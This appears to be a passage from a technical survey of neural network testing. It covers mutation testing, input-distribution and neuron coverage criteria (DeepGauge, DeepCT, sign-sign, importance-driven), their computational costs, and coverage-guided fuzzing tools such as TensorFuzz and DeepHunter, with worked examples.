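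Jahangirova and colleagues also checked how many of the faults in their review DeepCrime could reproduce. It could fully reproduce only 62 of 305 (20%), even if a tester applied it several times to the same network. This is partly because one collection consists of errors in the shape of the data, which DeepCrime can't introduce, and another uses a programming framework it doesn't support. Without those two collections, the share rises to 43%. DeepCrime also makes only one change per mutant, while 38% of the real faults involve more than one mistake.

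About 84% of the reviewed faults came from Stack Overflow, where posts often leave out the data or part of the code. Anyone compiling a collection of faults has to fill those gaps, and Jahangirova and colleagues consider the result not very different from making mutants by hand. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used 101 DeepCrime mutants to compare two test sets in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They say the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults and regard mutants as a workable substitute until it has one.

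## Measuring how varied and realistic the test inputs are

A test set can kill every mutant and still leave out many of the inputs the network will receive in use. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) split the test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. The left-leaning digits alone had a DeepCrime mutation score of 100%, the same as the full set. DeepCrime's alterations don't target features such as slant, so the score doesn't show that the right-leaning digits are missing. A tester can look for such gaps by measuring the inputs directly, but needs a sensible measure of how much two inputs differ.

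### Why pixel distance misleads

Suppose an image of 28 × 28 pixels, each either 0 or 1, shows the digit 1 as a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the line one pixel to the right switches 20 pixels off and 20 others on. Adding a short bar to the left from the top of the line switches on only six pixels but turns the 1 into a 7.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | A person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
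| Move the line by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the bar | 6 | 2.4 | 1 | 7 |

Under L1 and L2, the 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is. L∞ gives the same distance for both.

Photographs have the same problem. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dog that moves across a lawn. The picture still shows a dog on grass, but many pixels have changed. Testers who work with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, typically limit changes to an L2 distance of 3, which rules out such tests.

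A tester can compare features instead. If the features are the line's horizontal position and the length of the digit's bar, the original is (14, 0), the shifted 1 is (15, 0) and the 7 is (14, 6). The shifted 1 is now 1 unit from the original and the 7 is 6 units away, which is the right order. But the order depends on the units. Measuring only the position in tenths of a pixel would make the shift 10 units long, and the 7 would again be closer.

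Nobody can list the features of a photograph by hand, so testers use a trained network to extract them. They feed it an image and take the activations of one layer as the list of features. Two inputs are similar if their lists are close. Dola and colleagues explain that the same camera images could train one network to steer and another to detect pedestrians, and that the two would learn different features. They therefore use a separate network that learns from the images without labels.

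### Counting combinations of features

Input distribution coverage gets its features from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Each position in the list is a latent dimension. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) gives the example of a dimension that runs from thin to thick pen strokes, though developers don't control which features the dimensions capture.

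In an ordinary autoencoder, the latent numbers can fall anywhere. The encoder of a variational autoencoder instead outputs a mean and a spread for each dimension, and training maximises the average of this quantity over the training images:

```
E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))
```

Here x is an image and z is its list of latent numbers. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. KL measures how far q, the encoder's distribution for z, is from p, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. β controls how strongly this distance is penalized. Because the penalty keeps the distribution of latent numbers close to a known curve, a tester can divide each dimension into bins that should each contain an equal share of realistic inputs.

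Dola and colleagues first discard any test that looks out-of-distribution, since an encoder will produce latent numbers even for a blank image. Coverage measures based on neurons give credit for such inputs, as *TEASMA* (2023) points out. The team then encodes the remaining tests, using the means as the latent numbers, and ignores dimensions that barely vary between images. In one autoencoder for CIFAR-10, only 11 of 64 dimensions carried information. Finally, they count the combinations of bins that the tests reach:

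```
coverage = combinations reached / combinations possible
```

With k dimensions, each divided into b bins and taken t at a time, there are C(k, t) · bᵗ combinations of bins, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions from k. The team subtracts any that lie outside the region containing nearly all of the distribution.

For example, three dimensions with three bins each form three pairs of dimensions. Each pair has nine combinations of bins, so there are 27 combinations in total. If the bins have equal probability, their boundaries are at −0.43 and +0.43.

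| Test | Latent numbers | Bins | New pairs reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1.2, 0.1, 0.8) | low, middle, high | 3 |
| b | (−0.9, 0.2, 1.5) | low, middle, high | 0 |
| c | (0.3, 1.1, 0.9) | middle, high, high | 3 |
| d | (−0.7, −0.1, −1.0) | low, middle, low | 2 |

Test b adds nothing because it falls in the same three bins as a. Test d repeats one pair, low in the first dimension with middle in the second, and adds two others. The four tests reach 8 of the 27 pairs, or 30%. Nine well-chosen tests could reach all 27. (Dola and colleagues require an even number of bins, so that none straddles zero, but the 2020 paper allows any number.)

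The 2020 paper's main definition requires tests to cover every combination of bins across all the dimensions, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. Dola and colleagues' largest autoencoder has 63 informative dimensions, so dividing each into 20 bins gives more than 10⁸¹ combinations. They instead count the combinations of bins within each set of three dimensions, which reduces the total to about 318 million.

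One check of whether the measure responds to variety, and not just to the number of tests, used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes with known size, position and rotation. Test images in the two smallest size ranges gave a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images from a third size range raised this to 70.9%, while adding 221,212 more from the first two raised it only to 63.2%. In 585 of 750 such comparisons, images with new features raised coverage more than extra images with the same features did. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

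Their evidence that coverage tracks failures is much weaker. They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified tests, but they built each test set by adding inputs to the previous one. Neither measure can fall as a set grows, so a correlation close to 1 is almost guaranteed. The comparison with mutation testing has a similar flaw. Coverage fell from 59% for all the digits to 36% for the left-leaning ones, but some of that fall must come from having fewer images.

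The score also depends on the autoencoder. Dola and colleagues got different percentages for the same test images with different autoencoders, so two teams can compare their scores only if they use the same one. Users of ADEPT, the tool by Kao and colleagues, must supply a trained autoencoder to calculate this measure.

### One score for a whole test set

Bins have sharp edges. Tests a and b count as the same even though they are 0.7 apart in the third dimension, while inputs at 0.42 and 0.44 would count as different. Geometric diversity avoids this by calculating a single number from the features of the whole set:

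```
geometric diversity = det(V Vᵀ)
```

Each row of V lists one input's features, Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. For two inputs, the score is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are their feature lists, drawn as arrows from the same point. Inputs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square and score 1. Replacing the second with (0.8, 0.6), which points in a direction closer to the first, lowers the score to 0.36. Two identical inputs score 0.

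A single duplicate reduces a set's score to 0, however varied the other inputs are. The score is also 0 whenever there are more inputs than features. It changes with the number of inputs, so it is best used to compare sets of equal size.

Input distribution coverage shows which combinations are missing from a test set, which geometric diversity doesn't, and the decoder can turn those combinations into images. In an example from Dola and colleagues, three dSprites tests covered 11 of 20 bins, counting each dimension separately, and two decoded images covered the other nine. CIT4DNN, a later tool by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), generates whole test sets from latent combinations and can target rare ones.

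### Searching along the edge of correct behaviour

Another way to get realistic tests is to generate them from a model of the input domain, which describes each input by a few meaningful settings. A road, for example, can be represented as a smooth curve through a list of control points. Moving one point produces a different road, whereas changing random pixels in an image of a road mostly produces noise.

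DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella (2020) present in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, uses such models to find pairs of similar inputs where the network is right on one and wrong on the other. It represents digits as curves, as DeepMetis later did. Each pair starts as two copies of an input that the network handles correctly, one of them slightly altered. An evolutionary search then keeps altering the pairs and selects them by two scores:

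```
maximise  f1 = distance to nearest saved pair − k · distance within the pair
minimise  f2 = e(m1) · e(m2) if this is positive, otherwise −1
```

The first score favours pairs that differ from those already saved and whose members, m1 and m2, are close together. The second score, f2, uses a value e that is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. For digits, e is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other. If the two members have e values of 0.30 and 0.05, f2 is their product, 0.015. If bending the second digit slightly more lowers its e value to −0.02, the product becomes negative and f2 drops to −1. The network now classifies the first digit correctly and the second incorrectly, so the boundary of correct behaviour lies between them.

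Riccio and Tonella expected a good network to fail only on inputs that people also find hard or impossible. They tested two digit classifiers, with accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%, and showed 90 of the digits each one misclassified to people recruited online, with one person judging each image. People read 69 of the stronger classifier's digits correctly and 82 of the weaker one's, and were much less confident about the stronger one's. Most of these digits were still readable even for the stronger classifier, so it starts to fail well inside the range of valid inputs.

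The results for a simulated self-driving car were clearer. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the American guideline for the car's speed of 15 mph. A network trained on varied roads left its lane on 142 of the generated roads, one of which was valid. A network trained on a single wavy road left its lane on 229, of which 56 were valid.

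DeepJanus still relies partly on pixel distance because it compares digits using L2. A digit that has only shifted sideways can therefore appear to be a new input.

### Changing features that pixel limits protect

A model of the input domain works well for roads and digits, which can be described by a list of control points, but no such list exists for a photograph of a castle. Dunn and colleagues instead use a conditional generative adversarial network, which produces a picture from a class and a list of random numbers that the user specifies. If the tester specifies the class "palace", the network produces a new picture of a palace, so the tester knows the label without paying someone to assign it.

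The method then changes the picture by adding small amounts to the activations inside the generator. Dunn and colleagues alter only the first six of its 18 layers, because early layers tend to control large features such as an object's position. They limit the total size of these changes but not the resulting change in pixels. To make the tested classifier answer "castle", they use gradients to reduce this quantity:

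```
L = (highest confidence in any class except castle) − (confidence in castle) + c
```

The search ends when L falls below zero, which happens when the classifier's confidence for "castle" exceeds its confidence for "palace" by more than the margin c. For example, if c is 0.2 and the confidences are 0.60 for "castle" and 0.35 for "palace", L is −0.05 and the search stops.

To find out whether such tests reveal faults, Dunn and colleagues trained eight classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted how many visibly changed the irrelevant feature in the way expected from the fault. The table shows five of the eight classifiers.

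| Classes | Irrelevant feature | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on right or left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |

The figure for turning lemons into oranges is probably low because the generator rarely draws lemons surrounded by leaves. The team made these judgements themselves and knew what to look for. When they tested a standard high-accuracy classifier on the same pairs of classes, they found at least 200 failures for each pair, but none of the faults had such a simple description, so a tester would know that the classifier was wrong but not why.

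Dunn and colleagues also argue that their tests find different faults than pixel changes do. They took tests that had fooled the standard classifier and ran them on two networks trained to resist pixel changes. These networks were right on 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests, but only 27% and 24% of the generated ones. Some of the gap could come from generated images that no longer show the intended class, since people in the team's earlier experiments thought only about 80% kept their label. Even if the other 20% all counted as errors, the networks' accuracy on the rest would be about 34% and 30%, so a gap would remain. For tests that had fooled a second classifier, ResNet50, the gap was only about 10 points, and lost labels could explain roughly half of it.

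### How many generated tests are usable

A generated test input can be invalid or have the wrong label. If a search changes an image of a 5 into a scribble, the input is invalid because nobody can tell which digit it shows. If the search changes the 5 into a clear 6, the input is valid but its original label is wrong, so the tester records a failure when the network correctly answers 6.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) is the largest of these validity studies. The study covered five test generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of those inputs did not keep their expected label, so fewer than 84% are usable tests if the validators are right about validity. People accepted DiffGAN's images at broadly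 similar rates.

Automatic validators have trouble with lost labels. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) describes one that uses a variational autoencoder, which normally gives a higher probability to inputs that resemble its training data. It can reject the scribble but may accept the clear 6, because that looks just like the sixes it was trained on.

Such filters can also reject valid inputs. When Dola and colleagues brightened images of digits and clothing, their filter discarded the vast majority as out-of-distribution, although a person could probably still recognise many of them. If a car's training data contains no fog, a filter may remove the foggy images that the car most needs to be tested on. Results also vary by filter, as three filters kept 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of the same 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 tests.

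### What varied inputs can miss

The main objection to all these measures is that inputs can vary a great deal without changing what the network does. In the toy network, (0.2, 0), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.95, 0) are well spread out, but all three activate only h1. Adding (0.6, 0.5), which is only 0.22 from the second input, would activate h3. An autoencoder has the same limitation because it learns how images vary, whether or not those variations affect the tested network. Several of its dimensions could represent backgrounds that have no effect on the network's behavior. Dola and colleagues say that their measure is effective at finding faults when the faults are spread across the input distribution. If failures are concentrated in one small region, most of the tests in a varied set will fall outside it.

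Defenders of input measures usually reply that these are more practical because they don't depend on the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that developers may retrain a network hundreds of times while adjusting its settings, which changes its activations each time. A measure based on activations can also give two equally good networks very different scores on the same tests. If a neuron counts as active whenever its output is above zero, a single input activates nearly every neuron in a network whose neurons always output positive numbers, but far fewer in one whose outputs range from −1 to 1. An input measure gives both networks the same score. It also works when a company buys a network and has no access to its activations.

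This advantage lasts only while the data stays the same. If developers retrain the network on new kinds of images, they may have to retrain the autoencoder too, and the old scores will no longer be comparable with the new ones.

Byun and colleagues compared their own version of latent-space coverage with several neuron-based measures on nine networks for digit recognition, CIFAR-10 image classification and driving. Test sets built with their measure resembled the expected mix of inputs more closely than those built with the neuron-based measures, and revealed almost as many failures. Every measure's results varied considerably with the dataset, the network and the settings. The team recommends using input measures alongside measures of the network's internals, as testers of ordinary software already measure coverage of both requirements and code.

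## Counting which neurons the tests activate

A tester who wants to measure a network's internals has to decide what to count. A coverage criterion lists items that a test set should exercise and gives the share that it does exercise:

```
coverage = items the tests exercise / all items on the list
```

Testers of ordinary software count the lines or branches that their tests run. In a neural network, they can count single neurons, ranges of a neuron's output, groups of neurons, or routes through several layers. The choice affects how hard it is to reach 100% coverage and how much computing they need.

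Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria since Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. Of the criteria that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 73.4% use activations but not weights or gradients, 13.9% also use weights or gradients, and 12.7% use only inputs and outputs. Among those that use the internal states of ordinary feedforward networks, 33.3% count single neurons, 27.1% count something within a layer, 35.4% measure activity across layers, and 4.2% count individual connections. The number of new papers dipped in 2021, when several studies questioned whether coverage was reliable, and recovered from 2022 onward.

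### Single neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. In the toy network, q and t together reach 100% coverage at a threshold of 0, because q activates h1 and h3 and t activates h2. At a threshold of 0.5, they activate two of the three neurons, since h1 is 0.1 on q. Adding p, where h1 is 0.8, brings coverage back to 100%.

When the threshold is low, a few tests are often enough for high coverage. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a result from Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. But tests can cover every neuron and still miss an error. The toy network labels q and t correctly, and these two tests cover all its neurons, but it mislabels (0.6, 0.9). That input activates h2 and h3, which the two tests had already covered.

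Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several finer measures. They run the training data through the network, record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and divide the range between them into k equal sections. The tests then have to reach every section:

```
k-multisection coverage = sections reached, summed over all neurons
                          / (k × number of neurons)
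```

Suppose h1 ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training and k is 4, so each section is 0.2 wide. Input p falls in the top section and the other four inputs fall in the bottom one, so the five inputs cover two of the four sections. If h2 and h3 had the same range, the five inputs would cover 6 of 12 sections in total. Adding (0.6, 0.9) would raise this to 8, because it puts h2 at 0.3 and h3 at 0.5, both in uncovered sections. The new input therefore increases this measure, although it does not increase neuron coverage.

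Inputs u and v give h1 values of 0.12 and 0.08, both in the bottom section of its range, although the network labels them differently. The sections are equal in width regardless of where the network's decisions change. Dividing the range into eight sections would separate u and v, but only because a border would happen to fall at 0.1, where the label switches.

DeepGauge also has two measures for outputs outside the training range:

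```
boundary coverage          = (neurons pushed above their range
                              + neurons pushed below it)
                             / (2 × number of neurons)
strong-activation coverage = neurons pushed above their range
                             / number of neurons
```

The input (1, 0) gives h1 an output of 1, which is above 0.8. This input alone gives a boundary coverage of 1/6 and a strong-activation coverage of 1/3. No test set can take the toy network's boundary coverage above 50%, because all three neurons have a lower limit of 0 and ReLU never outputs a negative number. Any ReLU neuron that was off for at least one training input also has a lower limit of 0, so a low boundary score can partly reflect items that no test could reach.

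### The most active neurons in each layer

A fixed threshold treats neurons alike even if some normally produce much larger numbers than others. DeepGauge's layer measures instead rank neurons within each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. A top-k pattern lists the k most active neurons in every layer for a single input, and the tester counts how many different patterns the tests produce.

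With k set to 1, the most active hidden neuron is h1 for p, u and v, h3 for q, and h2 for t. The five inputs therefore reach 100% top-1 coverage and produce three patterns. Inputs p and q have identical scores but different patterns, and u and v share a pattern.

The table shows some of Ma and colleagues' results with ordinary test images. LeNet-5 classifies digits and has 268 neurons. VGG-19 and ResNet50 classify photographs and have 16,168 and 94,059 neurons, respectively.

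| Measure | LeNet-5 (10,000 images) | VGG-19 (5,000 images) | ResNet50 (5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| Multisection coverage, k = 10,000 | 37.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Boundary coverage | 8.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 14.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 49.3% | 58.8% | 26.8% |
| Number of top-1 patterns | 1,136 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

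Some of these numbers depend more on the set-up than on the tests. Each image puts each neuron in one section, so 5,000 images can reach at most 5,000 of a neuron's 10,000 sections, and the photograph classifiers could not have scored above 50% in the second row. Nearly every photograph produces its own pattern, even with k at its smallest value, so for large networks the pattern count is close to the number of images.

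DeepGauge also added adversarial examples to the test images and found that coverage generally rose. For ResNet50, one attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. The paper concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the additions doubled the size of each test set, which by itself tends to raise coverage. A fair comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images. The increase also depended heavily on the type of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes that fool the network, raised VGG-19's boundary coverage only from 2.8% to 2.9%.

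### Combinations within a layer

The toy network's failure on (0.6, 0.9) involves two neurons that the tests had activated separately but never together. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) deals with such cases by counting combinations of a few neurons at a time, much as Dola and colleagues do with latent dimensions. Its method, DeepCT, groups neurons from the same layer and treats each as either on or off. A group of t neurons has 2ᵗ possible states, and one of DeepCT's measures is the share of these states that the tests reach, over all groups of t neurons.

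With t set to 2, the toy network has three pairs of neurons, each with four possible states, for a total of 12 items. The table lists the inputs that reach each item.

| Pair | Both off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | none of the five | p, q, u, v | t | impossible |
| h1, h3 | t | p, u, v | none of the five | q |
| h2, h3 | p, u, v | t | q | none of the five |

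The five inputs reach 8 of the 12 states. One state they miss is h2 and h3 both on, where the failure occurs. A tester who noticed this gap might fill it with (0.6, 0.9) and find the failure, or with (0.2, 0.9), which the network labels correctly. Covering the right combination therefore makes it possible to find the failure but doesn't guarantee it.

Full coverage is impossible here because h1 and h2 can never be on together. A tester can easily see this from two lines of code, but in a trained network, a tester usually can't tell whether the tests missed a state or the network can't reach it.

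The number of states also grows quickly with the size of the group and the layer. A layer of 84 neurons has 13,944 states for pairs and 762,272 for groups of three. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion states for groups of three.

### Effects from one layer to the next

Sun and colleagues based four criteria on modified condition/decision coverage, which avionics guidance requires for the most critical software. To meet it, a tester has to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for example, has three conditions. If b is not 0 and c is not 4, changing a from 2 to 5 turns the decision from false to true.

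The team treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the preceding layer as its conditions. Each item to cover is a pair of neurons from adjacent layers, and covering it takes two inputs. A neuron switches if it is on for one input and off for the other. A value change is a difference in a neuron's value between the two inputs that the tester considers large, such as a doubling.

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Rest of the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
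|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | No neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | No neuron switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | No neuron switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | No neuron switches | Changes value without switching |

For each criterion, coverage is the number of pairs covered divided by the number of pairs in the network.

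In the toy network, inputs u and q cover the pair h3 and A under the sign-value criterion. Between these two inputs, only h3 switches, and score A rises from 0.12 to 0.8, well above the doubling that the team required in its experiments. For value-value coverage, the team required a factor of five. Inputs u and v don't meet that threshold because score A differs by a factor of only 1.5, even though the label changes.

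Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs. The reverse is not true, so sign-sign coverage is the stricter measure. But it is weaker than the ordinary-software measure it is based on. The team shows this with three neurons, a, b and c, and a neuron d in the next layer whose sum is 2a − 7b + c. The table gives each neuron's sum before ReLU.

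| Input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

The definition counts a sum of exactly 0 as on, so neuron a switches off, b stays on, c stays off, and d switches off. These inputs therefore cover the pair a and d. But switching off a alone would have reduced d to 0, which still counts as on. The rise in b from 0 to 2 turned d off. The criterion requires the other neurons not to switch but lets their values change, so inputs can cover a pair even when the first neuron did not cause the second to switch.

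Random inputs rarely meet such specific conditions, so the team searches for inputs that do. Once the tester fixes which neurons are on, a ReLU network becomes a set of linear equations. With the neurons as they are for u, the toy network's scores are A = x1 − x2 and B = 0.1. A standard solver can then find the closest input that meets the condition. The solver is practical for small and medium-sized networks, but the team uses a gradient search for larger ones. On ten digit classifiers, the solver reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage.

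DeepPath, a 2019 tool described by Guo and colleagues, extends the idea beyond two layers. It records which neurons are on along a path, which contains one neuron from each of several consecutive layers. With 100 neurons per layer, three layers contain a million paths with eight possible states each, or 8 million states in total. A fourth layer raises the total to 1.6 billion.

### Only the neurons that matter

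A tester can shorten the list by keeping only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, find these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's outputs. It starts with the score of the predicted class and passes that score back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron j receives a share from every neuron k in the next layer:

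```
R_j = sum over k of  (a_j · w_jk) / (sum over i of a_i · w_ik + ε) · R_k
```

Here a is a neuron's activation, w is the weight of a connection, R is relevance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For input q, A's score of 0.8 splits into 0.7 for h3 and 0.1 for h1. The tester adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals.

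The next step is to group each chosen neuron's training activations into clusters of similar values. Unlike DeepGauge's equal sections, the clusters follow the data, and an automatic score picks the number of clusters for each neuron. Coverage is then

```
importance-driven coverage = combinations of clusters reached
                             / combinations possible
```

where a test counts towards the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations.

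Suppose p, q, t and u are the toy network's training data and m is 2. The relevance totals are 1.02 for h1, 0.9 for h2 and 0.7 for h3, so the tester keeps h1 and h2. Each of these two neurons has a low and a high cluster of activations, which gives four combinations. Input p reaches high-low, t reaches low-high, and q and u both reach low-low. These inputs cover 75% of the combinations, the highest possible score, since h1 and h2 are never on together. Adding (0.6, 0.9) doesn't change the score because it also counts as low-low. The network fails on this input because of h3, which the method has left out.

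Gerasimou and colleagues drop far more than one neuron in three, using only 6 to 12 from a single layer, which has 84 neurons in LeNet-5 and 120 in the similar LeNet-4. They have little choice, because each added neuron multiplies the number of cluster combinations. Six neurons with two to four clusters each gave 64 to 486 combinations, and 12 neurons gave 4,096 to 69,984. All 84 neurons with two clusters each would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

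To check that the method picks neurons that matter, the team altered the pixels most relevant to each decision and measured how far the neurons' activations moved. In LeNet-5, the activations moved an average distance of 4.18 for neurons the method picked and 0.93 for neurons picked at random. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same relevance method picked both the pixels and the neurons. The relevance method also favours neurons with large activations, which have more room to change.

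In another test, the team added noise either to the most relevant 2% of pixels or to the same number of random pixels. Coverage was always slightly higher with noise in the relevant pixels. With six neurons in LeNet-4, it was 65.8%, compared with 64.2% for random pixels.

### What the counting costs

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Antidote or Placebo?* how the computation needed for most of these criteria grows. In the table, S is the number of tests, T the number of training inputs, m the number of neurons, and n the number of neurons in a layer. The last column leaves out the computation needed to run the tests through the network, which is the same for every criterion.

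| Criterion | Item counted | Steps grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron above the threshold | S · m |
| k-multisection | A section of a neuron's training range | S · k · m + T · m |
| Boundary | An output above or below the training range | 2 · S · m + T · m |
| Strong activation | An output above the training range | S · m + T · m |
| Top-k | A neuron among the k most active in its layer | S · (n log n, summed over layers) |
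| Sign-sign | A pair of neurons in adjacent layers | S · (S − 1) · m² |
| DeepCT | A state of t neurons in one layer | S · t · (groups of t neurons) |
| DeepPath | A state of a path through k layers | S · k · (number of paths) |

Computing neuron coverage for 10,000 tests on ResNet50 takes about 9 × 10⁸ steps. Checking every pair of tests for sign-sign coverage takes about 9 × 10¹⁷, roughly a billion times as many. Doubling the number of tests doubles the work for neuron coverage but quadruples it for sign-sign coverage.

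To find the training range, the tester has to run all the training data through the network, which for ImageNet means more than a million photographs, and repeat this whenever the developers retrain. Multisection coverage also needs memory for every section, or about 940 million entries for ResNet50 with 10,000 sections per neuron. A program can avoid the factor of k in the number of steps by finding the right section with one division instead of checking each in turn.

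Ren and colleagues give no figures for importance-driven coverage because it depends on relevance propagation, which they consider often impractical in testing.

### Other things to count

Most newer criteria refine one of the counts above, but a few count something else. Guo and colleagues describe one from 2023 that counts cause-and-effect links between neurons. It infers from the test runs which neurons influence which, and compares the result with the network's actual connections. Another from the same year records the gradients of the last layer's weights for each input and counts an input as new if its gradients are far enough from all earlier ones. A further measure calculates how the neurons in a layer vary together instead of counting separate items.

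Tools for testing networks that process sequences need to count other things, because the internal state of these networks changes at each step. DeepStellar (2019) groups similar states and counts the groups that the tests visit and the moves between groups. FalsifyAI (2023), a tool for networks that control machines, counts neurons that stay active for a set length of time, because a brief burst of activity may mean something different from a long one.

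### Using coverage to steer a search

Coverage can also help a tester find new inputs, as it does in DeepXplore and DeepTest. Coverage-guided fuzzing, an established method for ordinary software, makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that exercise something new. Odena and Goodfellow adapted it to neural networks in a tool called TensorFuzz. The basic loop is short:

```
corpus = a few starting inputs (seeds)
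repeat until time runs out:
    pick an input from the corpus and alter it slightly
    run the network on the altered input
    if coverage rises:                add the input to the corpus
    if the oracle rejects the output: report a failure
```

The last two lines are separate decisions. Coverage determines which inputs the search builds on, and the oracle determines what counts as a failure. An input can raise coverage without being a failure, or the reverse.

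TensorFuzz stores the activations of each input in its corpus instead of using a fixed list of items. A new input counts as new coverage if its activations are more than a distance L from all the stored ones. Suppose L is 0.2 and the corpus contains p and u. The activations of q are 0.70 from those of u and further from those of p, so q joins the corpus even though the network labels it correctly. The activations of v are only 0.04 from those of u, so v does not join. If A is the right label whenever x1 is larger than x2, v is still a failure, and an oracle that expects v to have the same label as u will report it.

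The result also depends on which activations the tester stores. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the class scores alone, or from the layer just before them. If the tester stored only the scores, q would not count as new, because its scores are identical to p's.

TensorFuzz chooses inputs from its corpus with a probability that falls exponentially with their age, on the theory that recent additions are more likely to lead to new coverage. It alters images by adding random noise, and it can limit the total change from the original seed so that the image probably keeps its class.

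Odena and Goodfellow tried TensorFuzz with three oracles. In one experiment, a failure was any calculation that produced "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as 0/0. They deliberately wrote part of a digit classifier's code badly so that such errors were possible, and confirmed that no image in the dataset caused one. TensorFuzz found an error in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

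Another experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers, as a phone might to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz altered test images by up to 0.4 per pixel and found a disagreement for about 70% of the images it tried, while random search again found none. Because the networks differ only by rounding, the disagreements probably occur on images where two classes have almost the same score. The experiment shows that rounding can change an answer, but it didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

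The third oracle was a list of ten forbidden words for a small network trained to write like Shakespeare. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the network to produce six of the words, and random search got it to produce one. Both also made the network repeat words, so coverage gave no clear advantage in finding repetition.

TensorFuzz does better in these comparisons, but they may not show that its coverage measure is the reason. A fuzzer builds on its earlier alterations, so it can move far from the seeds in small steps. Comparing TensorFuzz with a search that keeps altered inputs at random would show how much of the advantage comes from coverage rather than from accumulated changes.

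*DeepHunter* (2018) follows the same loop. It alters images in ways that should preserve what they show, and reports any change of label as a failure. It can guide its search with any of six coverage criteria. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), these include neuron coverage and DeepGauge's measures, and the tool can handle datasets as large as ImageNet. Later fuzzers mostly change how the search picks alterations. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists DeepSmartFuzzer, which plans a series of alterations with the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs, and DeepEvolution, which evolves a population of alterations.

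Guo and colleagues divide the loop into six steps: selecting seeds, ordering them, altering them, running the network, checking the result, and choosing which new inputs to keep. A tester can use coverage to order the seeds, guide the alterations and decide which inputs to keep. Checking the result still requires an oracle, and higher coverage does not help prevent its false alarms.

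## Whether coverage tracks the quality of a test set

A fuzzer such as TensorFuzz keeps an input when it raises coverage, which makes sense only if higher coverage means a better test set. "Better" could mean three separate things: the tests are more varied, they find more failures, or the tester is closer to being able to stop. In the toy network, q and t alone reach 100% neuron coverage, so a tester who stopped there would miss the failures on v and (0.6, 0.9).

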